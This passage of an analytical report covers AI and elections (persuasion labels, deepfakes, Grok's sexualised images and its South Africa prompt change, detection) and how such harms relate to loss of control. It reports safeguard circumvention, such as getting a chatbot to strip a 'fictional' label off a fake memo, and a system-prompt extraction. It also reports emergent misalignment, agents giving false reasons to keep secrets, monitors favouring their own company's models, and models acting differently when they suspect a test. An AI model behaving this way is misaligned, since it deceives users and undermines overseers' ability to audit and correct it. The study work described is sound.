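A common proposal is to label text that AI has written, and the EU's AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated content. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such labels make messages less persuasive. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o about one of four policies. Some were told that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. The messages increased support by 9.7 points on average. The AI label made no significant difference, even though nearly everyone who saw it believed it.

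The test was precise enough to rule out a reduction of more than about 2 points compared with no label. It used single messages on subjects few people had strong views about, so a label might matter more in a conversation or on a divisive issue. Labels also have other uses, such as helping people decide what to read.

Warning people that a chatbot may be set up to persuade them seems to work better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before the conversation, some participants read a short notice that models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. The notice reduced the change in people's views by about 48%, or an average of roughly 2 points on a 100-point scale. In the second experiment, also telling people which side the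 chatbot would argue for had no clear additional benefit.

This notice gives people a reason to doubt what the author tells them, whereas a label only identifies the author. The notice didn't significantly reduce participants' trust in AI generally. They read it immediately before the conversation, though, and people who saw it every day might stop reading it. The researchers also didn't test whether it makes people resist accurate arguments, such as a chatbot's evidence against a conspiracy theory. A campaign trying to manipulate voters would have no reason to show the notice, so the company that runs the chat service would have to add it.

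### Accuracy, training and audits

Requiring chatbots to be accurate would mean people hear fewer false claims, but it might not make chatbots less persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained open models on 9,000 successful conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by about 5 percentage points and persuasiveness hardly changed. Instructions alone aren't enough to ensure accuracy, since the models in the study by Lin and colleagues were told to be accurate and still made false claims.

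Limiting the length and speed of replies reduced persuasion by 4.2 points in the contest with debaters. But a chatbot that took a minute and a half to write a short paragraph would be useless for most other purposes. A developer could apply these limits only to political conversations, but they would also shorten honest explanations of policy.

Developers could instead train models to refuse to persuade people about politics, or to do it less effectively, but none of these experiments tested such training. The gap between the two versions of GPT-4o shows that post-training can change how persuasive a model is, so it could presumably make a model less persuasive too. The models that Chen and colleagues tested rarely refused to argue their side, and in the second experiment a model refused in only one conversation.

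This kind of training would protect only people who use models trained this way. In the 2025 experiments, an open model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when a reward model selected its replies. A campaign could use such a model without any safeguards large companies add.

Outside audits could help detect covert persuasion by chatbot companies. As Velez and colleagues point out, a hidden instruction can influence users only if it changes what the chatbot writes. An auditor could ask a chatbot the same questions every week and look for a sudden shift towards one side. This would work best for instructions added after the audits began. To find a slant that was there from the start, the auditor would need to compare the chatbot with others, or with an agreed standard of balance.

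## Harm done by models that follow instructions

Language models and image generators can also do harm by following instructions. During the 2026 American election campaign, people used them to make false evidence of voter fraud and videos of candidates saying things they never said. Users of the social network X used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs. In 2025, somebody at xAI instructed Grok to push a political claim on its users. In each case, the system did roughly what one party asked, and the harm fell on other people.

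### What chatbots do when asked for election falsehoods

Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, tested how chatbots handle false claims about American elections. Its researchers used the profiles and posts of real election deniers and put their claims to six chatbots. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that all six rejected the claims, even under pressure. Many people expected worse, since chatbots tend to agree with their users.

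Half of the rebuttals had an inaccuracy or a bad citation, according to Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026). Claude, for example, correctly explained why bribing one election worker couldn't rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Some of the bad citations were broken links to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down.

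A separate audit had much more favourable results. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that Kevin Greene of Princeton asked chatbots when, where and how to vote. For most kinds of answer, he found that about 92–95% were accurate, though accuracy was lower in Spanish. The two findings are compatible because a long rebuttal contains many claims. If an answer makes ten separate claims and each has a 93% chance of being right, about 52% of answers will contain at least one mistake. Few voters were exposed to these errors, as only 8% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election.

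The Brennan Center's researchers then asked for false evidence instead of false arguments. Every tool they tried produced some convincing fakes, including one of a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters. They also asked chatbots to write 100 prompts for making such material in bulk. Most chatbots refused, but Grok wrote the prompts, and its response noted that its rules didn't list election disinformation as a disallowed activity.

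Some safeguards were easy to undo. One version of ChatGPT would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a label marking it as fictional, and it refused to remove the label. A faster version removed it on request. A tool from the video company Runway drew someone tampering with a mailbox but replaced the ballots with ordinary letters, and Gemini put the ballots back.

*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that only one of the companies had made real safety improvements when the researchers repeated the image tests in October. ChatGPT now answered the same requests with cartoons. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its pictures, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting, with some garbled text, that it had refused to make in April.

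These tests measure capability, which is the right thing to measure for deliberate misuse because a propagandist will try several wordings and tools. Capability is a poor predictor of how a model behaves with ordinary users. The tests also don't show how much the chatbots add to what a propagandist could do with an open model or photo-editing software.

### AI-generated advertisements in the midterms

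The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks American political advertising, had found 33 AI-generated or AI-enhanced advertisements by May 2026 and 220 by mid-October. Campaigns and political groups had spent $137 million to show those 220, compared with less than $50,000 for such advertisements in the 2024 elections (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). After the vote on 3 November, total spending stood at $187 million (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*).

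For *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), the Wesleyan Media Project identified AI advertisements through news reports, labels disclosing the use of AI, and images that looked artificial to its staff. The total therefore omits advertisements in which the AI is hard to spot. It also includes obvious cartoons as well as deepfakes, because any visible use of AI counts.

In October, 27% of the advertisements carried a label disclosing the use of AI. The true share is probably lower, because labels make advertisements easier to find. Republican advertisers paid for 81% of the advertisements and Democrats for 12%. Journalists may have reported some parties' advertisements more than others', but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

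One of the advertisements shows New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, walking with New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and telling him not to say "affordable". *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Midterm Ads* (Chris Walker, 2026) reports that the conversation never happened and that the advertisement has no label. If its makers meant viewers to think the scene was real, the advertisement is manipulation under Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition.

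An advertisement from the Texas Senate race is harder to judge. Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate, had an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, deliver remarks Talarico had really made. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Josephine Walker, 2026) reports that the advertisement altered some of the wording and left out some context. An actor reading the same script would mislead people about Talarico's views just as much, but viewers would not mistake the actor for Talarico.

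Federal law doesn't regulate AI political advertisements, though more than 30 states had passed laws on them by June 2026, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*. Most of those laws require labels. Texas bans political deepfakes, but only in the 30 days before an election. PolitiFact found that by late June, AI advertisements against Talarico from the group Citizens for Sanity had already appeared about 1.4 million times on Facebook.

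### Influence operations from Russia and Iran

In October 2026, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes told Politico that Russia was using AI to discredit candidates for Congress. Both are Democrats, and they cited a classified intelligence report that the public can't check. Independent researchers had found similar activity. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) describes deepfake videos of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher urging people not to vote for Democrats. Bot Blocker, a project that monitors pro-Russian accounts, attributed the videos to a network known as Matryoshka.

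The videos probably reached far fewer people than their view counts suggest. Bloomberg found that some gained up to 200,000 views in the first hour and then no more, with almost no likes or reposts. Real viewers would have shared the videos at least occasionally, so most of the views were probably fake.

A video that falsely accused Talarico of sexual assault, posted on 20 October, got more than 1.3 million views. Researchers from Clemson University and two companies attributed it to another Russian operation, Storm-1516. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated the video's false claims. People who doubt a post on X might ask a chatbot about it, and if the chatbot repeats the accusation, they lose one of the easier ways to check.

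The Iranian operation that OpenAI reported in October relied on newspapers instead. According to Ahmed, its operators used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write stories in their names, then tried to place almost 100 of the stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets published them. OpenAI stopped the operation, but an editor who insisted on a video call with each new contributor might have stopped it earlier. The number of stories doesn't show how many people read or believed them.

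### Whether the fakes changed the vote

In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, a post-election report for NPR, Javaid (2026) is sceptical that the advertisements influenced voters. Talarico won despite being one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country, and the Republicans suffered heavy losses although their side paid for most of the AI advertisements. Republican strategists told NPR that campaigns were still learning how to use AI.

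These results make a very large effect unlikely, but a losing candidate may still have gained votes from an advertisement. Talarico's opponents may also have made so many deepfakes of him because the race was close. To isolate the effect of AI, a campaign would have to show an AI-generated advertisement to some randomly chosen households and a conventional one to others. No such study of votes or turnout seems to have appeared in the first month after the election.

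A study of whether the advertisements reduced turnout would also have to be very large. If turnout is about 50%, researchers need roughly 157,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of half a percentage point. A smaller study could easily find no effect even if the advertisements kept thousands of people from voting.

The evidence from 2024 was also reassuring. The Atlantic Council (2024) found that few deepfakes had the impact observers had feared, and that people treated most of them more like memes than evidence. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* concluded that generative AI had changed the information landscape less than people first expected. In the best-known American case, automated calls before New Hampshire's primary used a cloned voice of Joe Biden to tell people to save their vote for November, but Biden still won the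 primary. The recording reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make, according to the Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024).

But campaigns spent thousands of times as much on AI advertisements in 2026 as in 2024, so the earlier evidence can't show that heavy use is harmless. The chatbot experiments don't settle the matter either, because they measured the effects of conversations, whereas a deepfake is more like an ordinary advertisement, which usually changes few votes. AI may mainly make such advertisements cheaper. *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that consumers tended to prefer advertisements made by people.

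NPR's radio report *Postmortem of AI ads* (Javaid, 2026) raises the possibility that AI companies will use data they gathered during the campaign to aim future advertisements at very specific audiences. That would worry voters who value their privacy, but so far tailored messages have been no more persuasive than generic ones, or only slightly more.

Deepfakes could do harm without changing anyone's vote. Nate Persily of Stanford told Josephine Walker that the main danger is people dismissing real recordings as fake. A politician caught on tape can now claim that AI made the recording. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor adds that a fake can leave viewers with bad feelings about a candidate even when they know it is fake. Counting the people who were fooled would not measure either effect.

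### Sexualised images made with Grok

The women whose photographs Grok altered in early 2026 were third parties. From late December 2025, X users could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini or transparent clothing, and Grok would post the result publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

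The group based this estimate on a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made in that period. It didn't examine the prompts, so the total mixes altered photographs of real women with pictures of people who don't exist. Even if only a tenth were of real people, that would be about 300,000 images.

On 9 January, X limited Grok's image replies to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of users but did not protect women from harassers who paid. A few days later, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and British and European regulators opened investigations.

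Reuters then had its reporters test Grok with photographs of themselves and one another. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of their first 55 prompts. Many of the prompts stated that the person in the picture hadn't agreed or would find it humiliating, so Grok wasn't failing for lack of information about consent. Rival chatbots refused similar requests, which shows that a chatbot can follow a rule against sexualising people's photographs without their consent.

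The law has moved from punishing people who share such images towards banning products that make them. The American Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. By then, other people may have saved copies. The European Union's ban on "nudification" apps is meant to prevent the images from being made, and it also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The European Commission announced that the ban had begun to apply in December 2026, too recently for anyone to have measured its effect. People can still run open image generators on their own computers.

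### Grok's claims about South Africa

A chatbot can harm its users by following its owner's instructions. On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began answering questions about baseball and television with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. The next day, xAI said that someone had broken company policy by making an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt of Grok's account on X, which directed it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company didn't name the person or publish the altered instruction.

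The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci got Grok to output what appeared to be its instructions. They were to accept the claim of a white genocide in South Africa as real and to include this view even in answers to unrelated questions. Chatbots sometimes invent instructions when asked for them, so this is weak evidence of the exact wording, but it matches how Grok was bringing up the claim in unrelated answers.

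xAI promised to monitor Grok around the clock and to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It also published Grok's regular system prompt, which told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" of mainstream authority and media. This wasn't the first such change. In February 2025, an xAI manager had blamed an employee for an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

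In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI blamed outdated instructions that told it to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to be afraid of offending people. Grok carried an instruction further than the company wanted, whereas in May it had apparently done what the new instruction told it to do.

Users noticed the South Africa claims within hours because they were out of place. A subtler instruction would have been harder to spot, but the eight-week experiment with covert arguments suggests it might have persuaded few people.

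### How each view classes these cases

The narrow view's verdicts depend on whether the user's wishes count, as in Christiano's 2018 definition, or the developer's, as in his 2022 post:

| Case | Broad view | Narrow view, by the user's wishes | Narrow view, by the developer's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT removes the label from a fake memo | Misaligned with voters | Aligned | Misaligned or mistaken |
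| Grok writes prompts for election fakes | Misaligned with voters | Aligned | Aligned, if xAI didn't object |
| Grok undresses a woman in a photograph | Misaligned with the woman | Aligned | Depends on what xAI really wanted |
| Grok raises South Africa in a chat about baseball | Misaligned with the user | Misaligned | Depends on whether xAI or only an employee wanted it |
| Search tools repeat the lie about Talarico | Misaligned, if they could have checked | Mistaken | Mistaken |

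xAI's written policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people when Grok was undressing women. If the policy expressed what the company wanted, Grok was failing its developer. If xAI valued the attention more than the rule, Grok was serving it well. An outsider can't tell which from the images, but a company that leaves a popular feature running for days after complaints has given some evidence of its wishes.

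The broad view leads to a simpler verdict, but only by counting the wishes of people who never used the product. Counting them is easy to defend for the women in the photographs, since almost nobody thinks a stranger's request should outweigh their refusal. It is harder to defend for political advertising, because Talarico presumably wished that Paxton's advertisement didn't exist, but candidates wish the same about accurate attacks. The broad view therefore needs a further standard, such as a rule against deception.

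Calling a case misuse doesn't clear the developer of responsibility. OpenAI got ChatGPT to draw cartoons instead of fakes when users asked for images of election fraud, so it could have prevented some of the earlier fakes. The institutional view explains this best, because what made the difference was a company's decision about its product. That view applies even more clearly to the South Africa case, which the company could probably have prevented by requiring a second person to approve any change to the prompt.

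It is less clear what any one developer could do about Paxton's advertisement. His campaign had a large budget and could have hired another supplier, an actor or a conventional video editor. A state labeling law would apply whichever it used.

### Detecting AI-generated material

A provenance record is a signed note, attached to an image file, that identifies the tool that made the image. The tool computes a short code from the image's contents and signs the code with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature and recompute the code, which will no longer match if somebody has altered the image. A valid record is therefore strong evidence that the tool made the image, and false alarms should be rare.

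An image without provenance data could be a real photograph or a fake, because screenshots don't carry the data and many websites remove it when users upload a picture. California's AI Transparency Act, in force since August 2026, requires large AI companies to put provenance data in the images their tools generate and to offer a free detector. But Norden points out that one company's detector doesn't have to be able to read another's data.

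Ahmed (2026) reports in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most chatbots don't look for the records. In the Brennan Center's tests, chatbots often judged fakes to be real, including ones they had made themselves, and sometimes credited fakes to real photographers. Gemini improved after the law took effect because it began to read the records. It also became less confident and told users when it found no record either way.

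A watermark is part of the content itself, so it can survive a screenshot. One method for text, which researchers at the University of Maryland published in 2023, uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words before each word is chosen, and makes the model slightly prefer green. With an even division, an ordinary writer picks green about half the time. In a passage of *n* words with *g* green ones, the detector calculates:

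*z* = (*g* − *n*/2) / (√*n*/2)

If 130 words out of 200 are green, *z* is 30/7.07, or about 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked passages would score that high. If someone then rewrites half the words, about 65 of the untouched words and 50 of the new ones will be green. The total falls to 115, which about one in 50 unmarked passages would reach. A newspaper that used 115 as its threshold would wrongly suspect about 2% of its human contributors.

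OpenAI reported in 2024 that it had developed a text watermark but hadn't released it, partly because people could defeat it by translating or rewording the text with another model. Propagandists would have good reason to do this. A watermark also works only if the company that made the model adds one.

Classifiers look for statistical differences between human and AI material, so they don't need the maker's cooperation, but they make more mistakes. OpenAI's 2023 text classifier caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. If 100 of 1,000 articles sent to a newspaper were AI-written, it would flag 26 of them along with 81 written by people, so about three-quarters of the flagged articles would be human-written. OpenAI withdrew the classifier within six months. In another 2023 study, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by non-native speakers,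 so detection may itself be a source of discrimination.

Image classifiers can do better on pictures from a generator they were trained to detect. In 2024, OpenAI reported that its detector caught about 98% of pictures from its own DALL·E 3 and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of pictures that weren't AI-generated. It caught only 5–10% of pictures from some other companies' generators, so a propagandist could avoid it by switching to one of those.

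The Russian and Iranian operations came to light partly through a different method, investigating the accounts. A chatbot company can see that one customer has asked for seven journalists' biographies and dozens of articles in their names, which is suspicious even if each article looks genuine. Researchers outside the company can look for accounts that post the same videos together, or view counts that jump and then stop rising. These outside checks also work on material that people wrote or filmed themselves.

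To find political manipulation operations, companies have to read or automatically scan some users' conversations, which reduces those users' privacy. The error rate of these searches is also unknown, because nobody has a list of the operations that investigators missed. Two teams searching independently could make a rough estimate. If one found 20 operations, the other found 10, and five were on both lists, the first team would have caught half of the second team's cases. If it also caught half of all operations, its 20 finds would suggest a total of about 40. The real number would be higher if both teams tended to notice the same clumsy operations, or if more careful operators ran open models on their own machines, where no company can see the prompts.

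## Whether these harms share causes and remedies with a loss of control

In a loss of control, AI systems act against the people responsible for them and nobody can stop them. If biased scores, leaked secrets and covert persuasion have the same causes, work on either problem could help with the other. Otherwise, the two kinds of work may just compete for researchers and money. This is the main practical reason to care what "misalignment" covers.

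### Hostile answers from training on insecure code

The best evidence for a shared cause came from an accidental discovery. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. According to *人工知能*, Nature Asia's summary of the published paper, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The misaligned answers included violent advice and calls for AI to enslave humanity. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

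They also trained models on secure code, and on the same insecure code presented as material for a security course. Neither made the models broadly hostile, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), so the flaws alone can't explain the effect. The difference may lie in what an answer implies about its author, since a teacher who supplies a flawed example on request is being helpful, unlike a programmer who slips the same flaw into a customer's software.

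The 20% figure overstates how often this happens. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it comes from eight questions the researchers selected after seeing interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, comparing each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o again became misaligned, most of all in tests of deception. Only two of the open models became misaligned in both of their training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters.

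In the open-model runs where the effect appeared, the model had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before it did, so developers could often avoid the effect by stopping training earlier. But they would have to know to look for it, and the largest models, which seem most susceptible, are also the ones people worry about losing control of.

### The "persona" explanation

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Training on wrong advice about any one of these subjects led to malicious answers on others, but training on correct advice didn't. To find the cause inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many simpler patterns called features. They looked for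 features that had become more active after training on the wrong advice.

One of these features responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the badly trained models behave better. Because the researchers changed the feature directly, these results are evidence that it helps cause the behaviour rather than just accompanying it.

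Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes the model more likely to imitate characters who would give such advice, and those characters also behave badly in other ways. Some reasoning models wrote that they were adopting a "bad boy" persona.

Later experiments support this. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and traced them to web text about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking a small set of persona directions in one model's activity throughout fine-tuning reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding the same directions to a model with no bad training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4%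 of the time.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) doubts that persona explanations will hold generally, because they depend heavily on particular training sets. It also objects to explaining emergent misalignment by treating models like people, and studies how the training data relate to what the model already represents. Researchers could test persona explanations by using persona features to predict which new training sets will make a model hostile, before testing its answers. If the predictions failed on unfamiliar kinds of data, the sceptics would have the stronger case.

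### Whether bigotry is part of the effect

Some of these experiments did produce or measure bigotry. Wang and colleagues took a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had no safety training and asked it for views on women and men. Its first answer was about equality and respect, but after training that rewarded it for writing insecure code, it answered that "women support and entice, and men lead and protect". The researchers chose this answer as an illustration, so it shows that the effect can include sexism, but not how often it does.

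Larger tests have since covered discrimination. Schreiber and Goldstein's 240 prompts included 30 on explicit bias. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues scored discrimination separately from seven other behaviours, such as deception and hostility to humans, using about 400 test items for each. They trained eight open models on 13 datasets and excluded test items on the same subject as the training. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment differed greatly in which behaviours had increased, so a model with a high overall rate has not necessarily become more discriminatory.

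Wang and colleagues noticed that models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about violating people's privacy or gaining control, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice.

None of this shows that ordinary bias comes from a hostile persona. The hiring audits found gaps in models that nobody had deliberately trained on bad answers. Many of those gaps favoured women and applicants with Black names, which isn't what one would expect from a bigoted persona. The penalty for African American English looks more like old prejudice, but a model could have learned it from its training text without adopting a hostile persona.

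Fine-tuning can also cause bias and privacy failures when the training data contains no bad examples. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on answers that were all appropriate in their original setting, then tested them in settings where the same behaviour was wrong. Depending on the model, failure rates rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1% on gender equality and from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2% on privacy.

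Google's Gemini may have gone wrong in a similar way when it applied a preference for variety to pictures of Vikings. If so, these failures and emergent misalignment happened because training on a narrow task changed behaviour more widely than the developer intended. This common cause is so general, though, that a fix for one failure might do nothing for another.

Researchers could test for a shared cause directly by training one copy of a model on biased hiring decisions and another on fair ones, then checking whether only the first begins to deceive its developers or seek power. They could also weaken the toxic persona feature in an ordinary model and measure its hiring gaps again. If the gaps shrank and the model still judged qualifications well, the case for a shared cause would be much stronger.

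### Tools that serve both purposes

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has helped with both problems. Karvonen and Marks reduced hiring gaps by removing the directions along which models represented race and gender. A similar method, blocking persona directions, prevented emergent misalignment. Such methods may also give early warning of misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the model still scored zero on their misalignment test.

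However, these researchers knew what they were looking for. Karvonen and Marks could compare a model's activity for Black and white people, and Wang and colleagues began with a model that was openly malicious. A developer who wants to know whether a model is hiding a plan has no such starting point. A fair test would have one team plant a secret fault in a model and another search for it with tools developed to study bias. If the second team usually succeeded, work on bias would be useful preparation for finding hidden goals.

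Bias audits may carry over more directly. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) ran what amounts to a correspondence audit with the names of AI models in place of applicants' names. They gave coding agents a set of answers to grade, all written by a single model but labelled as coming from different ones. The agents gave higher scores to answers labelled as coming from more capable models. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also scored answers labelled "Claude Opus 3" higher than those labelled "GPT-4o".

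The result matters for control because companies use models to monitor other models, and a monitor that favours its own company's products could overlook their misconduct. But the biases in the study were often small, and none of the tests involved high-stakes work. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias from Claude Code but not from OpenAI's Codex. Researchers could test whether the bias weakens oversight by giving a monitor identical records of sabotage under different model names and comparing how many it misses under each.

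Training on human ratings is a limited remedy for both discrimination and loss of control because raters can't penalise faults they don't notice. A rater can penalise a slur, but a rater who sees one résumé score can't tell whether it would have been different under another name. Similarly, a rater may approve a long computer program without noticing that it cheats. Wang and colleagues found that models trained to cheat on real coding problems became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, although they didn't become broadly malicious.

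The remedies may differ, however. A developer can expose bias by showing raters two copies of the same case with different names. Faults in work that is too difficult for the rater to check can't be revealed so simply. Better ratings could therefore make hiring models fairer without making very capable systems easier to control.

### Where success does not carry over

Some remedies that worked on one problem haven't helped with the other, or even with a related version of the same problem. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested the effect of changing the material about AI in models' pretraining data. A model trained on extra material about well-behaved AI was less misaligned at first. But it still became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, as did the other three models in the study.

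Repairs can be incomplete too. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had started giving hostile answers after training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, which almost eliminated the hostile answers. Training on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, but the resulting model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. A developer who checked only for hostile answers would have missed the remaining problem.

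Better privacy might even make AI agents less honest. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulated a workplace where AI agents assign tasks on behalf of employees. Two employees, Alice and Carol, have told colleagues in confidence that they avoid Bob because he harassed them. Either Alice or Carol has to work with him. Their agents can read these messages but are told not to reveal private matters, and they are repeatedly asked why they don't want the task.

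Of the 135 agents running open models that tried to avoid Bob, 107 gave a false or misleading reason, such as claiming that Alice was better suited to the other task. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone. With no confidentiality instruction, 71% disclosed that the employee wanted to avoid Bob. With a moderate instruction 29% did, and with a strong one 1% did.

This would pass a privacy audit that counted only disclosures, but a company that wants to keep control of its agents needs them to report their reasons truthfully. The drop in disclosure doesn't prove that strict confidentiality causes deception, because an agent could also decline to explain or accept the task. The scenario also ruled out most of the options a real employee would have, such as asking a manager to decide. Researchers could test whether agents with a strong confidentiality instruction remain honest if they can answer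 that the reason is private. If they do, developers may not have to choose between confidentiality and honesty.

### Models that suspect a test

Audits of bias and tests of dangerous behaviour both assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, warns that this assumption fails if a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour as a result. Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), the institute ran several models in simulated environments to follow up a security incident. In a majority of runs, most of the models considered whether services such as the code-sharing site GitHub were simulated.

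A model that suspects it is being tested may not be sure of it. Every model except GPT-6 Astra stated more often that the services were real than that they were simulated, and a model often said both in the same run. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. Reading a model's reasoning for signs of suspicion could therefore miss most cases.

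Some direct evidence suggests that test-like prompts change measured bias. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) measured which pronouns six open models would use for people with traits such as long hair or a moustache. When a prompt mentioned gender or looked like a test question, the models became more likely to use "they" and less likely to use "he". But a prompt that asks for a "gendered pronoun" also changes the question, so the models may have responded to the wording without recognising a test.

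In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) asked 14 models to divide $10,000 among people requesting financial help. In the transparent version, the requests were identical except for the names, which signalled race. In the disguised version, the requests also described different circumstances, which Lukk balanced across racial groups to keep the effect of race measurable. The racial gap was $36 in the transparent version and $121 in the disguised one. This fits the idea that models suppress bias when they detect an audit.

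Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) offer a strong reply in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They tested five newer models on hiring, lending and medical cases. When all the candidates had the same application, the models ranked them equally every time, even when the only difference was a hobby. Models should treat identical applications equally, so doing so isn't a sign that a model is hiding something. The models described 89% of these transparent comparisons as tests of fairness or bias, but only 2% of the disguised ones. Even so, the disguised comparisons showed no racial or gender gap that remained after correction for the number of comparisons.

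The study's hiring results were precise enough to rule out a penalty as large as the biggest one Lukk found in rankings, but its lending and medical results were less precise. Vohra and Ravikiran also couldn't test whether recognition causes equal treatment, because nearly all cases with identical applications showed both. Differences in the models or the material may explain why the two studies got different results.

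Political tests have a related problem, because a model may adapt its answers to the apparent questioner. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models standard political questionnaires, and all six leaned left. When the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share of answers closer to Democrats' views fell by 28 to 62 percentage points. When asked to guess who was asking the standard questions, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of the time.

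That suggests some of the measured slant comes from models answering as if to please an academic. But the answers hardly changed when the questioner claimed to be a university researcher studying AI. Either the models were already treating the questioner as one, so the claim added no information, or awareness of an audit has little effect on the political slant of their answers.

There is less evidence on privacy and persuasion. Agents in *Trilemma* often wrote that they might be in a test, but this doesn't establish that the suspicion made them guard secrets more closely. No experiment seems to have directly measured whether suspecting a test makes a chatbot more or less persuasive. In most persuasion studies, the model is told to persuade a real person, so it has less reason to hold back than in a test of whether it would manipulate people unprompted.

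To test whether a model's awareness of being tested distorts these results, researchers would need to change only that awareness. They could give the model the same résumés, private files or political questions each time, and adjust its internal activity to raise or lower its suspicion of a test. They would also need to check that the adjustment didn't affect its general ability. If hiring gaps or leaks grew as suspicion fell, existing audits would be underestimating these harms.

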